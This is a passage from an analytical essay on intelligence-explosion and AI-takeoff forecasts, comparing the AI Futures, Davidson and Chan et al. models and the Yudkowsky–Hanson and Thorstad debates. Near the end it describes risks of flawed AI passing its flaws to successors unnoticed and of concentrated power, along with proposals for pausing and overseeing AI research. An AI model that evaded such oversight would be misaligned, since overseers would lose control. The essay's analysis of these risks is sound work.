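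Lifland's simulations give a 26 percent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

Changes to the structure of the *AI 2027* model have moved its forecasts more than new data has. The model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, without becoming harder to improve. Correcting this assumption and an overestimate of AI's early contribution delayed the forecast for automated coding by about two years. Accounting for the compute used in experiments added another year. Further changes brought the total delay to about five years.

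The original model used METR's time horizon to predict when coding would be automated, which made its forecast very sensitive to how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a critic of the method reports that changing this one input could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

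The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to date this milestone, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the programmer method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers are now only 4 percent faster, which he considers roughly a lower bound, reaching the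 milestone takes 44 months. This change in the starting point moves the date by less than two years, compared with 21 years for the input that METR examined.

The August update also made two changes that affect takeoff after automated coding. The model now includes the time needed to train a new AI with better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also now expects research taste to improve faster, which has the opposite effect. The reason is early results from a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at predicting which research would work, on tasks where the answer could be checked. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

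| Model | Period covered | Chips | Main result | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI able to do 20% of tasks to AI able to do all | Growing | Median of about 3 years | Effective compute needed to cover that range |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Full automation of AI research onwards | Fixed | 60% chance of 3 years' progress in 1 | Initial speed-up and r |
| AI Futures (December 2025) | Automated coding to superintelligence | Growing | Lifland: 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | How fast research taste improves |

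The three results measure different things, though they look similar. AI could take three years to cross Davidson's range and another three to reach superintelligence, or it could cross the range slowly and then reach superintelligence within months. The models are also not three independent pieces of evidence, because Davidson worked on two of them and all three use the same kind of equation for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo found it striking that his three methods for dating automated coding gave nearly the same answer, but he chose the inputs for all of them, and according to the update, existing views may have influenced such choices.

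### Better researchers and more researchers

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argued that using intelligence to improve intelligence would bring high returns. People have advanced technology with brains that have hardly changed in thousands of years, while an AI could also improve its own equivalent of the brain. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that larger brains kept bringing benefits that outweighed their drawbacks. He considered extra researchers a poor substitute for smarter ones, so models based on the number of human researchers would understate what AI could do.

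Mathematically, this is a claim about how much research a gain in software produces. Suppose each doubling of software is worth q doublings in the number of researchers. If r is the value when q is one, acceleration requires qr > 1. Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of r would have been 0.6 if software gains had brought only more copies, so q has to exceed 1.67. Their two rough sources for q suggest 1.7 and 2.5, and the lower figure is barely above the threshold. The argument is therefore important, but it depends on q, which researchers have hardly measured. The evolution of the brain is little help in estimating it, because it reflects survival and reproduction among apes and early humans, not success at AI research.

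Smarter researchers could speed up progress through better research taste, even with a fixed number of experiments. Lifland estimates that the best researchers at an AI company get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI that improved from the median to that level would make about four times as much progress with the same chips. A larger gain would require better taste than any human has shown, and some experiments will always fail for reasons nobody could have predicted.

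A high q does not determine how fast takeoff would be. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve dramatically in weeks or hours. A 100,000-fold improvement takes about 17 doublings, so each would have to take about ten hours for the whole improvement to fit into a week. Leading training runs take about three months. A takeoff that fast would need either a long series of large improvements that work without retraining, or training methods that are already more than 200 times as fast as today's when the takeoff begins.

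### One winner or many

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea that one project could start small and outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that most progress consists of many small improvements, which firms buy, copy and build on, so a project that developed everything alone would fall behind a world that shares its improvements. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make discoveries that improved its own design much more than anyone else's, and that it would not have to share them.

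Burtsev's matrix of laboratories makes the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky precise. Suppose two similar laboratories each have an internal reproduction number a, and each receives a transfer b from the other's gains. Their combined extra gain is multiplied by a + b in every cycle, while the difference between them is multiplied by a − b. If a − b is below one, the difference shrinks, and Hanson is right to doubt that a single laboratory would win. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a − b to be above one, so that the difference grows.

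Many combinations of a and b give a fast takeoff without a winner. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.3, for example, the combined gain grows by 50 percent per cycle while the difference shrinks by 10 percent. Hanson accepts that growth could be fast, and has suggested that an economy of emulated human minds could double in about a month.

Transfers between companies depend on how much the companies reveal. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's investigation partly to avoid helping its competitors. If other companies become more secretive as AI does more of their research, b will fall. A constant delay in copying also matters more if progress speeds up. The August update puts the best Chinese models about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the true gap may be larger. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, four months would equal more than three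 years of progress at today's pace.

### A steep slope or a sudden jump

Paul Christiano expects AI progress to be continuous but steep. He expects that before any AI can do all AI research, an earlier one will do most of it, only slightly worse or at a higher cost. Companies with a lot to gain will use that AI too, so the world will already be changing quickly when full automation arrives. He considers the leap from chimpanzees to humans a poor guide to AI progress, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to make technology, whereas companies deliberately look for improvements in AI.

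Growth can be continuous and still alarmingly fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such growth to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Davidson's three-year takeoff is continuous in this sense.

Whether the last tasks produce a jump depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ. Suppose a company already has AI labour equal to 1,000 times its human staff. In the task model, its research capacity, as a multiple of what people could do alone, would be:

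| Tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 207 |
| 99% | 100 | 959 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With σ at 0.61, the company gets most of the benefit before the last tasks are automated, as Christiano expects. With σ near zero, automating the last 1 percent of tasks multiplies research capacity by ten. That change would feel sudden if one new model could do all those tasks, but gradual if AI learned them over several years. Christiano's view therefore holds only if σ is fairly high or progress through the final tasks is slow.

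His argument also bears on what happens after full automation. If AI speeds up research for several years beforehand, it will already have found many of the easier improvements, so r may be lower when AI takes over the rest. Companies will also have had time to shorten their training runs, which makes a fast explosion more likely. These effects work in opposite directions, and in a simulation that begins with full automation, the sizes of both are guesses.

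### The case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom have not shown that AI's intelligence would keep accelerating until it was far above the human level. He regards their claim as extraordinary and in need of strong evidence. He doubts it because good ideas get harder to find, any essential component that fails to improve can become a bottleneck, and resources are limited. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

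The argument that ideas get harder to find rules out a software explosion only if r, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, is below one. A common example is Moore's law, since doubling chip density around 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over that period, so r was about five. Diminishing returns in software would have to be much steeper than they were for chips to rule out an explosion.

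Bottlenecks are a serious objection if σ is below one and automation stalls. In Tadepalli's simulation, AI's ability to take over new tasks was too weak for sustained acceleration in 14 percent of draws, while gains in efficiency were too weak in 44 percent. Thorstad's point about diminishing returns is therefore the stronger objection in that model. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, and a low σ there would make the bottleneck objection much stronger.

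Linear gains in performance do not by themselves rule out an explosion. If intelligence is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, it rises linearly while efficiency grows exponentially, and it accelerates when the growth rate of efficiency rises. Linear gains do count against an explosion if AI's usefulness for research also rises only with the logarithm of efficiency. Doubling efficiency from 1,000 to 2,000 would then increase research input by just 10 percent, and with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency would fall by 25 percent. Cunningham and colleagues have rough evidence against this assumption, since they think the percentage gain in research from each additional ECI point has been rising.

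Chalmers's repaired version of Good's argument can work without an r above one, because it needs only a finite series of proportional improvements. A hundred successive improvements of 10 percent multiply to a nearly 14,000-fold increase. That takes 125 years if each cycle lasts 15 months, and about eight years if each lasts one month. Thorstad is right that Chalmers has not shown the improvements will continue, but a series that falls short of his definition of a singularity could still produce AI far more capable than people. Whether takeoff is fast then depends on the length of the cycles.

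### What the September 2026 paper claims and asks for

Chan and colleagues' paper brought this debate to a wider group of researchers. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They claim that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the available evidence, but don't say how likely it is. They write that AI could automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Extending the recent trend in METR's time horizon, they tentatively suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that take people months.

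The paper, which Davidson and Eth co-wrote, judges that current AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. This judgement draws on Cunningham and colleagues' calibration and on Ho and Whitfill's evidence on diminishing returns, so the paper is better seen as an assessment of existing research than as a new test of it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, besides the uncertainty about r and about compute for experiments, they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They add that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, so much depends on how widely AI can learn from problems with checkable answers.

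Chan and colleagues worry that an explosion could leave society too little time to respond. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. With fewer humans involved in research, a flawed AI could pass its flaws on to its successors unnoticed. A government or company with a modest lead could turn that lead into overwhelming power. They consider all of this uncertain because experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even superhuman AI, and AI could also help with safety research.

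They ask governments for three things. The first is better information, through standard reports from AI companies, outside evaluation of models before companies use them internally, and perhaps auditors inside the companies. The reports would include how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would narrow the range for r and show how much research depends on compute.

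Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways to control the pace. Options include requiring safety measures before a company continues development, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and developing the means to pause particular research in data centres. Countries would need ways to verify any agreement, because each would fear that the others were racing ahead. Finally, they want governments to prepare for the effects with emergency plans, defences against biological attacks and safeguards on government use of AI.

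These powers carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favours, and that delaying AI would also delay its benefits. They still want governments to prepare now, because an explosion could move faster than normal policymaking. In their example, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.
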